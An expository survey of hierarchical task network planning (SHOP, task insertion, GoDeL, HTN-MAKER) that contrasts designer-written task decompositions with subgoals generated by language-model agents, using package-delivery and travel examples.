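# Who sets the subgoals: task decompositions written by designers and plans generated by language models

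## Tasks, methods and authority over a subgoal

Task decomposition replaces a large task with a set of smaller ones, along with any ordering among them. Planning programs have worked this way for half a century, and *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to NOAH, a planner from 1975. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a person called the domain author writes down in advance how each kind of large task may be broken up. A program then searches for a combination of those breakdowns that works in the situation at hand. Agents built on large language models also break up tasks, but the model usually produces the smaller tasks itself, without anyone having written them beforehand.

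A subgoal is an intermediate result or task that an agent pursues for the sake of a larger one. Roughly speaking, the designer decides the subgoals of an HTN planner, and the model decides those of a language-model agent. But "decide" covers several different things, which are hard to distinguish without knowing how the two kinds of system run.

### How an HTN planner works

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) defines an HTN problem as a state, a task list, a set of methods and a set of operators. The state is a collection of facts, such as "the package is at office A". The task list holds the tasks still to be done. Some tasks are primitive. A single action carries out each of these, and an operator describes that action by the facts it needs, adds and deletes. The other tasks are compound, and the planner has to decompose them using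 methods. A method is a rule that names a compound task, the preconditions under which the rule applies, and the subtasks that replace the task.

Package delivery is a stock example in the field. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use one to introduce their planner, and a slightly fuller version is enough to show the whole mechanism. A package sits at office A in one city and has to get to office B in another. Trucks drive only within a city, and planes fly only between airports. The author supplies three methods:

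- To deliver a package between cities, truck it to the local airport, fly it to the other city's airport, and truck it to its destination.
- To truck a package from one place to another in the same city, if a truck is where the package is, load the truck, drive it and unload it.
- To fly a package between airports, if a plane is where the package is, load the plane, fly it and unload it.

SHOP (the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, from 1999) always processes the first task in its list. If that task is compound, SHOP replaces it with the subtasks of a method whose preconditions hold in the current state. If the task is primitive, SHOP checks the operator's preconditions, updates the state, and moves the action from the list to the end of the plan. SHOP stops when the list is empty.

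Let the task list be [t, t₁, …, tₙ], the state s and the plan π. Decomposing t into subtasks u₁, …, uₖ changes the list to [u₁, …, uₖ, t₁, …, tₙ] and leaves s and π unchanged. If t is primitive, applying its operator reduces the list to [t₁, …, tₙ], changes the state to (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts, and appends t to π.

Suppose truck 1 is at office A, the plane is at airport A and truck 2 is at airport B. The run then looks like this, with compound tasks in italics:

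| Step | What the planner does | Task list afterwards | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | *deliver to office B* | office A |
| 1 | Decompose the delivery | *truck to airport A*, *fly to airport B*, *truck to office B* | office A |
| 2 | Decompose the first truck leg | load truck 1, drive, unload, *fly to airport B*, *truck to office B* | office A |
| 3 | Load truck 1 | drive, unload, *fly to airport B*, *truck to office B* | truck 1 |
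| 4 | Drive to airport A | unload, *fly to airport B*, *truck to office B* | truck 1 |
| 5 | Unload truck 1 | *fly to airport B*, *truck to office B* | airport A |
| 6 | Decompose the flight | load plane, fly, unload, *truck to office B* | airport A |
| 7 | Load the plane | fly, unload, *truck to office B* | plane |
| 8 | Fly to airport B | unload, *truck to office B* | plane |
| 9 | Unload the plane | *truck to office B* | airport B |
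| 10 | Decompose the second truck leg | load truck 2, drive, unload | airport B |
| 11 | Load truck 2 | drive, unload | truck 2 |
| 12 | Drive to office B | unload | truck 2 |
| 13 | Unload truck 2 | (empty) | office B |

All of this happens in the planner's model of the world, before any truck moves. The output is a plan of nine actions. SHOP generates the actions in the order they will be carried out, so it has the exact current state available whenever it tests a precondition. Its successor, SHOP2, kept this feature (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011).

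If truck 2 had been somewhere else, no method would have applied at step 10. The planner would have backtracked (returned to an earlier choice to try an alternative), but with only these three methods it would have found none. Real domains have more methods. Xu and Muñoz-Avila wrote eight for their version, including one for a truck that is not yet where the package is. Even a small set like this can govern a lot of behavior. With three cities and five packages to move, the number of actions in a plan ranged from the low 50s to the high 70s.

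### A task is not a goal

In standard HTN planning, compound tasks are "just names or symbols", as *More than a Name?* by Bercher, Höller and colleagues puts it, with no preconditions or effects of their own. The task name "truck to airport A" therefore doesn't mean that the package should be at airport A. In the table, this task leaves the list at step 2, before the package has moved, and the planner never checks whether the package got there.

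*UMCP*, a 1994 formalization of HTN planning by Erol, Hendler and Nau, distinguishes goals from compound tasks. Having a house is a goal, a property that someone wants to be true of the world, while building a house is a compound task. Buying a house achieves the goal but does not perform the task. A round trip to New York is also a task rather than a goal, because the traveler ends up where the trip began and no description of the final state would capture what the trip was for. UMCP has a separate type of task for goals, which requires the stated fact to be true at the end. If it is true already, doing nothing counts as success. An ordinary compound task has no such condition, so a planner like SHOP will not check whether a package has already arrived unless the domain author has written a method for that case.

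A compound task, then, gets its meaning from its methods. "Truck to airport A" means load, drive, unload, because that is what the author wrote. An HTN author fixes the intermediate ends indirectly, by writing procedures with those ends in mind.

The gap matters when the author makes a mistake. Suppose the truck method lacks its last step, unloading. In the delivery above, the planner would happen to detect the error, because loading the plane requires the package to be at the airport and it would still be in the truck. In a delivery within one city, no step follows the drive, so the planner would return "load, drive" as a correct plan, and the package would stay in the truck.

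For the 2000 planning competition, SHOP's team wrote the domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them. As a result, SHOP produced incorrect solutions to some problems, and the judges disqualified it from those domains. Nau and colleagues, who report this, point out that a proof of the planner's correctness doesn't help here, because it shows only that the planner handles the author's description properly, not that the description matches the intended domain.

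People accept a planner that depends so heavily on its author mostly for speed. Nau and colleagues describe methods as the "standard operating procedures" that people would normally follow in a domain, and report that such knowledge can sometimes reduce the time needed to solve a problem from exponential to polynomial. Georgievski and Aiello recount a dispute after the 2000 competition over whether giving a planner this much knowledge was cheating. Whether or not it was, the methods already contained a good part of the solution before the planner started.

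In the standard formalism, compound tasks have no stated preconditions or effects. Researchers have since found ways to add them, and a task that has them, called an annotated task, can be checked against the world.

### Choosing a method and adding one

Every HTN planner has to choose between options, such as several methods that fit the same task or two trucks that are both at the office. It picks one and backtracks if that choice doesn't lead to a plan. SHOP2 lets authors influence even these choices with a sorting rule, such as cheapest first, that sets the order in which the planner tries the options.

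An HTN planner cannot go outside the methods to insert an action just because it would be useful. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) lists this among the main differences from classical planning, where a planner may use any sequence of actions that leads to the goal. An HTN plan has to be derivable from the author's methods (the parse criterion), so reaching the destination some other way does not count. Without the flight method, the planner in the delivery example fails at step 6, even though the plane is there and the domain includes the actions of loading, flying and unloading, and somebody would have to add a method.

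*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) shows how much flexibility a system can have without any such addition. Its simulated rescue boat uses an HTN planner to formulate goals while under way. When the boat is full, its goal is to deliver the survivors to the base. When it has located survivors and has room, it heads for the closest one. If it finds at the base that some passengers are missing because waves pushed them overboard, it returns to the area it surveyed last. Otherwise it surveys coastlines. A new goal goes on top of a stack, and the boat can resume the interrupted one afterwards.

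The boat sets its own agenda in a limited sense, since it selects among goals at run time. But the designer wrote all four kinds of goal and the conditions that trigger them, as an ordered list in which the first matching entry applies, and the boat cannot add a fifth kind. The designer also had to attach two tests to every goal, one for whether it has succeeded and one for whether it has become unachievable, because ordinary HTN tasks come with neither.

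### How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the two interact in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model may respond with a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to edit. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, often many times for one request. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user, such as confirmation that it has added the requested file.

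SHOP stops when its task list is empty, and this agent stops when the model writes its closing message. Neither rule by itself requires checking the state of the world. An agent can check, by running a test or looking up a tracking number, but the basic loop doesn't require it.

This loop has no method library, so the breakdown of the task has to come from the model or from instructions in the prompt. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing approaches into two groups. In some agents, the model decomposes first, writing out all the subtasks before working through them. An early example is HuggingGPT, in which a language model splits a request into subtasks, notes which depend on which, and assigns each to a specialized model. Other agents interleave the two, working out one or two subtasks at a time and using the results to settle the next.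 ReAct, which alternates a step of written reasoning with an action, is the best-known version.

For the delivery, a decompose-first agent would write "truck, flight, truck" before acting. If the airline then cancels the flight, the plan fails, and the agent needs an additional mechanism to repair it. An interleaving agent would get the package to the airport, see the cancellation, and only then plan the next step. It copes better with surprises, but over a long job it can drift from the original request, a weakness that Huang and colleagues point out. They were writing about the models of early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models reduce the trade-off but don't remove it, because it comes from the order of planning and acting. The two approaches are also easy to combine. Codex, for example, can update its plan as results come in.

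Either way, the model can produce a breakdown that nobody wrote for it. After the cancellation, it might propose phoning the recipient to ask whether next week would work. An HTN planner could propose this only if its author had written a method that included phoning.

### Four powers over a subgoal

"Who sets the subgoals?" now looks like too coarse a question. Authority over a subgoal consists of at least four powers, and different parties can hold them:

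- **Proposing**: putting a subgoal forward in the first place.
- **Limiting**: settling which subgoals are permissible.
- **Judging**: determining whether the agent has achieved the subgoal.
- **Revising**: changing or dropping the subgoal once it is in place.

This division is a tool for comparing the cases that follow, and planning researchers do not use it as standard terminology.

In the SHOP run, the author proposed the subgoal of getting the package to airport A in general form ("truck it to the local airport"), and the planner filled in the airport and the truck. The author could also limit the planner's options by leaving out other methods. Nobody really judged the subgoal, for the reasons above. The planner could revise it while planning by backtracking to another of the author's methods, and the author could revise the methods between runs.

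In a bare language-model agent, the model proposes the subgoal, decides when it is done, and can change it at any time. The harness limits the agent through the tools it provides. This limit is weaker than the one an HTN author imposes, because a list of allowed tools restricts single actions, whereas methods restrict how actions combine. An agent with permission to drive the truck can drive the package around town for hours. SHOP couldn't put that in a plan, even though each drive would be legal, because no method leads to it.

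Each power can also have a different holder. In a hypothetical courier firm, a language model suggests the flight, company policy allows only two airlines, a barcode scan at the airport counts as arrival, and a human dispatcher may switch the package to an overnight truck. If the model's own report replaced the barcode scan, the proposals and limits would stay the same, but a package forgotten in a van could be recorded as having reached the airport.

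Revising a plan can undo a limit in a similar way. If the firm checks the airline only when the model submits its first plan, and the model may rebook freely after a cancellation, then the two-airline policy no longer restricts the model once a flight is cancelled.

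## The 1998 travel domain: methods as limits on acceptable plans

HTN methods specify how a planner can perform a task and prevent it from performing the task in any other way. *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains* (Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava, 1998) illustrates this with a small travel domain, in which an agent in Phoenix has the goal of being in San Francisco. The compound task "travel" has two methods, going by bus and going by train. Going by bus is itself a compound task, and its only method has three steps: get on the bus, buy a ticket, and get off at the destination. The method also requires the agent to stay on the bus until its stop and to keep the ticket after buying it. Going by train works much the same way. The domain also contains a hitchhiking action that takes the agent straight to its destination, but no method includes it.

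### The parse criterion

A classical planner only has to reach the goal, so it could send the agent by bus with a ticket, by bus without a ticket (the description of getting off a bus doesn't require one), or by hitchhiking. An HTN planner accepts the bus ride only if the agent pays, and it doesn't accept hitchhiking.

The test resembles parsing a sentence. A string of words is an English sentence only if the rules of grammar can produce it. Here the methods are the rules and the actions are the words. "Get on, buy a ticket, get off" parses because it is a bus trip, and a bus trip is a way of traveling. "Get on, get off" and "hitchhike" don't parse because no method produces them. The planner in Barrett and Weld's *Task-Decomposition via Plan Parsing* (1994) builds plans from primitive actions and parses them as it goes, discarding any partial plan that the author's methods couldn't have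 produced. Kambhampati and colleagues credit this work for their definition of an acceptable plan, which must both achieve the goal and parse.

*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) includes an example that shows how the criterion affects subgoals. An agent wants to be in New York and has no driver's license. A classical planner looks for actions that achieve the goal and turns their unmet preconditions into new subgoals. Driving requires a license, so getting one becomes a subgoal, and so does learning to drive. The resulting plan would work, but a designer who finds it unacceptable can write the driving method so that it applies only if the agent already has a license. The planner then rules out driving instead of making the license a subgoal.

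### Whose intent?

Kambhampati and colleagues say that methods encode "user-intent". They use "user" to mean the domain writer, who prescribes what a good plan looks like, rather than the person who wants to get to San Francisco. de Silva, Padgham and Sardina, in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, also use "user-intent" this way, for the behavior that "the programmer deems acceptable".

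Erol and colleagues use the word "user" both for the person who gives the planner a task and for the person who writes its methods. In one of their examples, the user describes a trip to Las Vegas and asks to get rich before seeing a show. In another, the user writes the driving method. The double meaning is harmless if one person does both jobs, but most people who give a planner a task haven't written its methods, and they can easily disagree with the person who did. For example, a student with ten dollars might be happy to hitchhike even if the method writer would rule it out.

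The 1998 paper doesn't explain why its travel domain leaves out hitchhiking. Perhaps the designer considered it too dangerous or unreliable, or never thought of it. The planner treats these cases alike because the methods don't include the reasons for an omission. Those reasons affect how seriously to take a traveler's complaint. The ticket rule protects the bus company, so a traveler's wish to ignore it doesn't count for much. If the designer left out hitchhiking for the traveler's own safety, the traveler has a better case for being consulted.

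The traveler does have some influence, because whoever poses an HTN problem supplies the initial tasks and can attach constraints to them, such as the order of events in Las Vegas. These constraints can narrow the options, for example to trains only, but can't add any. A traveler could get around this by requesting "hitchhike" by name, since the initial tasks may include primitive ones, but then the traveler has done the planning that the software was meant to do.

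Some later work separates constraints by source, which at least makes it possible to see who wanted each one. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints*, Xiao, Herzig and colleagues point to HTN systems for combining web services in which some constraints express the user's preferences and others enforce regulations.

A reasonable defense of letting the author decide is that people who ask for a trip don't list everything they would object to, and the author's omissions supply sensible defaults. This is convincing for fare dodging, which nearly everyone would want excluded, but weaker for hitchhiking, which travelers disagree about.

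### Two kinds of completeness

Suppose the planner returns no plan for getting the agent to San Francisco, although a driver is waiting to give it a lift. Kambhampati and colleagues say the planner isn't broken, and they distinguish two properties to explain why.

*Planner completeness* means that the planner can return every plan that the methods allow. This is a property of the algorithm that its designers can prove once and for all. *Schema completeness* means that the methods (or "reduction schemas", the older term) cover every desirable plan for every problem of interest. No proof about the algorithm can establish schema completeness. Similarly, a parser that works perfectly will still reject every question if its grammar lacks a rule for questions.

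Only the methods' author can vouch for schema completeness, because the methods are the system's only definition of "desirable" and the planner has nothing to compare them with. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend interactive validation, in which people examine what the methods can and can't produce, though they admit this can be tedious. They were surprised by how rarely papers on applied HTN planning acknowledged its importance, and named one exception, Steve Chien's work on an image-processing system for NASA.

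People who write planning domains usually have good methods for some parts and none for others. The 1998 paper calls such domains "partially hierarchical" and gives domain authors a way to say which parts are finished. An author can mark a condition as *hierarchicalized* to assert that every desirable way of achieving it goes through one of the compound tasks meant for it. The mark works like a note on a bus timetable saying that all services are shown, which lets a reader conclude from a blank at 3 a.m. that there is no bus.

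In the travel domain, the author can rule out hitchhiking by marking the condition of being at a location. Without that mark, the planner allows hitchhiking even though no method covers it, because the set of methods may be incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues would still have the search try the methods first.

The planner rules out fare dodging in both cases, because when it needs a new step to achieve a condition, it has to choose the most abstract one available. Getting off a bus in San Francisco would achieve the goal, but that is part of going by bus, which is part of traveling. So the planner must start from "travel" and work down, adding the ticket purchase along the way. Hitchhiking isn't part of any larger task, so this rule doesn't exclude it. An earlier planner called DPOCL, the subject of *Decomposition and Causality in Partial-Order Planning* (1994), had no such rule. Kambhampati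 and colleagues criticize it for treating a compound task and one of its own steps as rival ways to achieve the same condition, which lets the planner take the step and skip the rest of the task.

Starting from the most abstract task can go wrong too. Suppose the agent collects train tickets and its only goal is to have one. Going by train includes buying a ticket, so it achieves this goal, and the planner would send the collector on a train journey. To prevent this, the domain author lists the *primary effects* of each compound task, meaning the purposes for which the planner may use it. For going by train, the list would include being at the destination but not having a ticket. The 1998 paper assumes that domain authors will choose these effects carefully.

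The marker gives the author finer control over the limits than methods alone do, but the author then has to know both what the methods contain and where they are exhaustive.

### What methods can demand

An author could ban fare dodging without methods by making a ticket a precondition of getting off the bus. This leaves open which limits do require methods.

One way to find out is to treat each action as a letter and each plan as a word. The set of all plans that solve a problem is then a language, and computer science has a standard ranking of languages by how complex their structure is. In 2014, Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, used this ranking to compare versions of HTN planning. They extended the comparison to classical planning two years later, as Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning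 Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*. Some of their examples are very small:

- **At least two.** A method can require the same action twice, say two inspections in a row. A goal state can't, if actions always have the same effects. The second inspection leaves the world exactly as the first one did, so any goal that is satisfied after two inspections was already satisfied after one.
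- **Every order but one.** Methods can allow three actions in any order except *a*, *b*, *c*. A goal state can't single out that order. If the other five orders all work, the sixth must work as well.
- **Equal numbers.** Methods can require any number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. One method expands the task into "*a*, the same task again, *b*", and another ends the recursion with "*a*, *b*".

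Conditional effects, which depend on the current state, narrow the gap between classical and HTN planning because they let an action advance a counter. Höller and colleagues show that classical planning can then express every *regular* language, the lowest class in the ranking. That covers the first two examples and others such as "a multiple of three". It doesn't cover equal numbers, because a fixed set of facts can count only up to some limit. HTN problems with fully ordered methods can express exactly the next class, the *context-free* languages, which includes equal numbers and nested brackets. When subtasks may interleave, HTN planning can also express some languages outside that class.

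So methods can constrain the shape of a whole plan in ways that no description of its final state can. This expressiveness also makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. A planner that tries every possibility will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't.

The proof builds on a known result that no general algorithm can determine whether two context-free grammars have a word in common. Erol and colleagues turn any such pair of grammars into a planning problem with two compound tasks, one whose methods follow the rules of the first grammar and one whose methods follow the rules of the second. The planner has to perform both tasks and may interleave their actions. Each letter has two actions, which can be pictured as writing the letter on a slate, in the first task, and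 erasing it, in the second. A letter can be written only on the first task's turn, and erased only on the second task's turn and if it is on the slate.

Suppose the first grammar produces some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, and the second produces some number of *a*'s followed by exactly two *b*'s. Their common word is *aabb*, and the plan is to write *a*, erase *a*, write *a*, erase *a*, write *b*, erase *b*, write *b*, erase *b*. Because writing and erasing alternate, the second word must match the first letter by letter, so a plan exists only if the grammars share a word. An algorithm that could always tell whether a plan exists could therefore also tell whether any two such grammars share a word, which no algorithm can do.

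This seems odd because the world in the example has only three facts (*a* is on the slate, *b* is on the slate, whose turn it is) and therefore at most eight states. In classical planning, the problem would be easy, because any loop that returns to an earlier state can be cut, and a planner only needs to check plans that never visit a state twice. In HTN planning, a method may require the actions in a loop, in which case the planner cannot cut them.

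The result rarely affects a planner like the one in the delivery example, which works through its tasks strictly in order. Erol and colleagues show that the question becomes decidable when all tasks are totally ordered. Domains with totally ordered tasks are common, making up 24 of the 33 in the hierarchical track of the 2020 planning competition.

### The cost of writing methods

The main objection to HTN planning is that somebody has to write the methods. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, say that domain models with this kind of guidance typically take a great deal of human effort, and Xiao and colleagues call it a challenge to provide every method for every compound task. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, researchers working on reactive agents also complain that an HTN agent can't respond well to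 situations its author didn't anticipate, because the author wrote no methods for them.

Defenders of HTN planning can answer that the knowledge often already exists. Kambhampati and colleagues start by observing that many fields have experts willing to share their planning experience. The tutorial slides *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* suggest, with a question mark, that the approach's popularity is a sign that methods are easy to obtain. That is plausible for an organization with written procedures, but it supports only the claim that experts can write down the usual ways of doing things, and schema completeness also requires the unusual ones.

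In the 1998 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues respond to the complaint about flexibility by letting domain authors start with an incomplete set of methods. The planner uses methods where they exist and ordinary actions elsewhere, and the author adds methods with experience to tighten control. Kambhampati and colleagues think this resolves the complaint, but it does so only for conditions the author hasn't marked as hierarchicalized. For marked conditions, the agent is intentionally as inflexible as before.

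### Letting the planner insert actions

Another reply, called HTN planning with task insertion, still requires the planner to decompose the initial task using the methods, but lets it add primitive actions anywhere in the plan. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, by Alford, Bercher and Aha, points out that the designer can then specify only part of the hierarchy and leave the planner to supply what is missing.

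Xiao and colleagues give the example of a trip to the center of Melbourne. The only method is to fly there, which leaves the traveler at the airport. With insertion, the planner can add a taxi ride.

Geier and Bercher (2011) proved in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that insertion also makes it decidable whether a plan exists. Their proof has two steps, and both limit how long a plan needs to be.

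The first step removes recursion. A decomposition forms a tree, with the initial task at the top and actions at the bottom. If a compound task occurs below another occurrence of itself, the lower occurrence and its subtree can replace the upper one and everything under it. This removes some actions from the plan, but the planner can insert any action, so it can put them back. Any plan that uses recursion can therefore also be produced without it. If there are *c* compound tasks and no method has more than *b* subtasks, a tree without recursion yields at most *b*^*c* actions.

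The second step removes loops. The planner can insert actions freely between two actions that the methods require, so it can also cut any stretch of inserted actions that returns to an earlier state. With *v* facts there are 2^*v* possible states, which limits the number of insertions. So if a plan exists, there is one with at most *b*^*c* × (2^*v* + 1) actions.

In the travel domain, *b* and *c* are both 3. If ten facts were enough to describe the world, the limit would be 27 × 1,025, or 27,675 actions. Checking every plan up to that length would be impractical, but there are finitely many, so the question can be answered in principle.

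Suppose the first grammar produces *ab* and the second produces *abb*. The words don't match, but the planner can now insert an extra "write *b*" and complete the plan. The methods can no longer enforce an exact match, so the hard problem that depended on it disappears.

Geier and Bercher say that insertion may change what methods mean, from specifying "what must not be in a plan" in ordinary HTN planning to specifying "what has to be in a plan". Höller and colleagues' work on plan languages supports this. With insertion, the author can still demand at least two inspections but can't demand exactly three, because the planner may add a fourth.

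In the travel domain, the agent would still have to take a bus or train and buy a ticket. But suppose the author's task is to travel from Phoenix to San Francisco, and the agent starts in Tucson. The planner could insert a hitchhiking trip to Phoenix before the bus ride, so the ban on hitchhiking would no longer hold.

An author can keep a prohibition by attaching it to the states that the plan passes through. Xiao and colleagues describe a robot that must always keep 10% of its battery for emergencies. It has to clean the floor, which takes a full battery, and then the table. If the reserve is a constraint on every state while the robot cleans, the planner correctly finds no plan. A checkpoint between the two jobs, an empty action whose precondition is a charge above 10%, doesn't enforce the reserve, because with insertion the planner can drain the battery on the floor, recharge, and then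 pass the checkpoint. Xiao and colleagues prove that adding constraints on states doesn't put the plan-existence problem in a higher complexity class.

Planning with task insertion was mainly theoretical for years. In 2025, Pantůčková and Barták, in *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, presented what they describe as the first implemented planner for it. In their version, the domain's author also lists which actions the planner may insert. In their example, a truck, a package and a customer are at three different locations. The delivery method includes only loading the package and unloading it at the customer's location. Driving is a permitted insertion, so the planner adds a drive to the package and another to the customer. It can't insert extra loading or unloading.

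The planner works in two stages. A parser expands the methods into a sequence of actions, ignoring all preconditions and trying short sequences first. A classical planner then inserts permitted actions until the whole sequence can run. Each of the original actions produces a token that the next one needs, which keeps them in order. If the classical planner fails, the parser supplies another sequence.

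Pantůčková and Barták found no standard test problems that required insertion, so they made two sets. One was a transport domain with all the route-finding removed, and its solutions had up to 564 actions. The other had pizza recipes that left out fetching the ingredients. They also tested a variant that inserts actions as soon as it meets an unsatisfied precondition. In the pizza domain, that variant made a separate trip for each ingredient, while the main version often carried several at once. The main version was slower on the hardest problems, and for three of the ten pizza problems it couldn't prove within five minutes that its plan was the shortest. It may never stop if no plan exists, even though Geier and Bercher proved that the existence of a plan is decidable.

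Both domains were built with gaps of a known kind, so the tests show that insertion works in practice but not how often it would fill the gaps in a real set of methods.

The list of permitted insertions lets the author regain some control. In the travel domain, an author could permit withdrawing cash and walking to the station but leave hitchhiking off the list, which would restore the ban without another method.

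### When no method works

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents face the problem of missing methods while they are acting. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of recipes much like HTN methods. It starts carrying out a recipe that suits the situation and tries another if that one fails. When every recipe fails, some BDI agents can fall back on classical planning. Developers have used BDI agents for unmanned vehicles and air traffic control.

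Earlier systems of this kind produced plans made only of primitive actions, which discards the programmer's knowledge just when the agent has to make a new plan. De Silva and colleagues argue that the new plan should reuse the programmer's compound tasks wherever possible. This keeps the plan closer to what the programmer finds acceptable and still lets the agent switch to another recipe if one step fails.

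de Silva and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that has to send soil results from two locations. Reusing the largest available tasks gives a four-step plan: drive to the first location, do a soil experiment, drive to the second location, and do another experiment. But each experiment ends by opening a connection to the lander, sending the results and closing the connection, so the rover has to reopen the connection for the second experiment. They prefer a plan that breaks the experiments into smaller parts and keeps the connection open during the second drive.

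This saves two actions, but whether it respects the author's intent depends on why the recipe closed the connection. de Silva and colleagues assume that an open connection uses negligible battery power. If it used a lot, the author would have included the "redundant" steps to save power, and the plan should keep them.

GoDeL, a planner from 2013, treats methods as suggestions rather than requirements. In *The GoDeL Planning System*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues attach methods to goals instead of tasks. GoDeL first tries methods and single actions that directly help with the current goal. If those fail, it looks for *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every solution, and adopts the ones it has methods for as subgoals. As a last resort, it chains actions together one at a time. If a plan exists, GoDeL can find it with any set of methods, including none.

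Shivashankar and colleagues tested this by removing methods. Their full set for package delivery had one method for deliveries within a city, one for deliveries between cities, and one for flights between airports. Without the method for deliveries between cities, GoDeL did about as well as it did with all three. Any such delivery has to pass through the airports, so the landmarks supplied the same subgoals as the missing method would have. With only the method for deliveries within a city, plans were nearly twice as long and took almost ten times as long to find, and GoDeL had to build about two-thirds of each plan by chaining actions.

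This is good evidence that an author can save some effort, at least in domains where the missing subgoals are unavoidable. It also shows that a planner can generate subgoals its author didn't write. But GoDeL drops the parse criterion entirely, so any plan that reaches the goal counts as a solution.

The differences are easier to see in the travel domain. Suppose the agent starts in Phoenix with no money, and the domain has an action for withdrawing cash that no method mentions. The planners would then treat three plans as follows:

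| Planner | Withdraw cash, then ride with a ticket | Ride without a ticket | Hitchhike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTN planning | no | no | no |
| 1998 planner, location marked as hierarchicalized | yes | no | no |
| 1998 planner, location unmarked | yes | no | yes |
| HTN planning with unrestricted insertion | yes | only in addition to a paid ride | only in addition to a paid ride |
| GoDeL | yes | yes | yes |

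Ordinary HTN planning looks needlessly strict in the first column, since hardly any author would object to a visit to a cash machine. The objection about unforeseen situations is most persuasive here, and every alternative in the table answers it. Hitchhiking is a harder case. If buses and trains are on strike, GoDeL will plan for the agent to hitchhike, while a planner with a marked condition will report that it has no plan. Reporting failure is better if the author left hitchhiking out because it is dangerous, since the traveler can then decide whether to take the risk or stay home. But if the author merely forgot it, the traveler loses a good way to get to San Francisco.

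Neither insertion nor GoDeL's landmarks add to the author's methods, so the planner has to work around the same gap in them whenever it recurs. Shivashankar and colleagues suggested, as future work, that a planner could learn new methods by generalizing from landmarks.

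## HTN-MAKER: methods learned from example plans

The program HTN-MAKER (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) learns methods from plans that have already worked. It takes the operators of a domain, a set of example plans with their starting states, and a list of annotated tasks. It outputs a set of methods that an ordinary HTN planner can use. It doesn't use a language model, and each method can be traced back to a stretch of an example plan.

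One annotated task might be "deliver the package to a location", with the effect that the package is at that location. In *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Plan Traces*, an earlier account of the program from 2007, Hogg and Muñoz-Avila point out that such a definition specifies what a task accomplishes but not how. The delivery task, for instance, doesn't mention trucks. They also say that these definitions are not hard to write, since people usually know what they might ask a planner to do.

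### From a plan to a method

HTN-MAKER first computes the state of the world after each action in the example plan. It then examines the stretches of the plan, taking shorter ones before the longer ones that contain them. If a task's preconditions hold at the start of a stretch and its effects hold at the end, HTN-MAKER treats the stretch as a way to perform the task and makes a method from it.

HTN-MAKER finds the method's preconditions by *goal regression*, which works backward from the effects to the facts that the actions depended on. If it copied the whole starting state instead, the method would apply only when every other truck and package was back in the same place.

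Let g be the facts that must hold after an action a. The facts that must hold before it are

R(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that a deletes no fact in g.

Goal regression takes a goal, removes the facts that an action adds, and puts in the facts that the action needs. For a longer plan, it starts with the last action and uses each result as the goal for the action before it. It skips actions that add none of the facts in the current goal.

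Suppose a truck and a package are at a depot, and the plan is to load the package, drive to a shop in the same city and unload it. The task's effect is that the package is at the shop.

| Action, last one first | Adds | Deletes | Needs | Must hold beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unload at the shop | package at shop | package in truck | package in truck, truck at shop | package in truck, truck at shop |
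| Drive to the shop | truck at shop | truck at depot | truck at depot, depot and shop in same city | package in truck, truck at depot, depot and shop in same city |
| Load at the depot | package in truck | package at depot | package at depot, truck at depot | package at depot, truck at depot, depot and shop in same city |

No action in the table deletes a fact that the goal contains at that point. This is always true of single actions in a successful example, because the goal facts held after the action.

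HTN-MAKER then replaces the constants with variables. The depot becomes any location, the shop any other location in the same city, and the truck any truck. It also reuses what it has already learned from shorter stretches, so this one plan produces three methods for delivering a package:

- If the package is in a truck at the destination, unload it.
- If the package is in a truck elsewhere in the same city, drive to the destination, then *deliver the package*.
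- If the package and a truck are together elsewhere in the same city, load the package, then *deliver the package*.

The planner can start with whichever method fits, so it can also deliver a package that is already on the road. HTN-MAKER adds a fourth method, which does nothing, for packages that have already arrived.

Replacing constants with variables requires deciding which features of the example were coincidences. Hogg's dissertation on the program, *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks* (2011), gives the example of a truck that happens to start at the package's destination and drives off to fetch the package. One version of HTN-MAKER requires the two locations to be the same, so the method it learns works only for trucks that start at the destination. Another version uses a separate variable for the truck's starting point, so its method works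 for a truck anywhere in the city.

### Subgoals that nobody listed

With HTN-MAKER, the annotator decides what counts as achieving a subgoal by writing the task's effects. Nobody made that judgment in the SHOP delivery. HTN-MAKER could not learn the faulty "load, drive" method from the example above, because the effects require the package to be at the shop, and it isn't there when the truck arrives.

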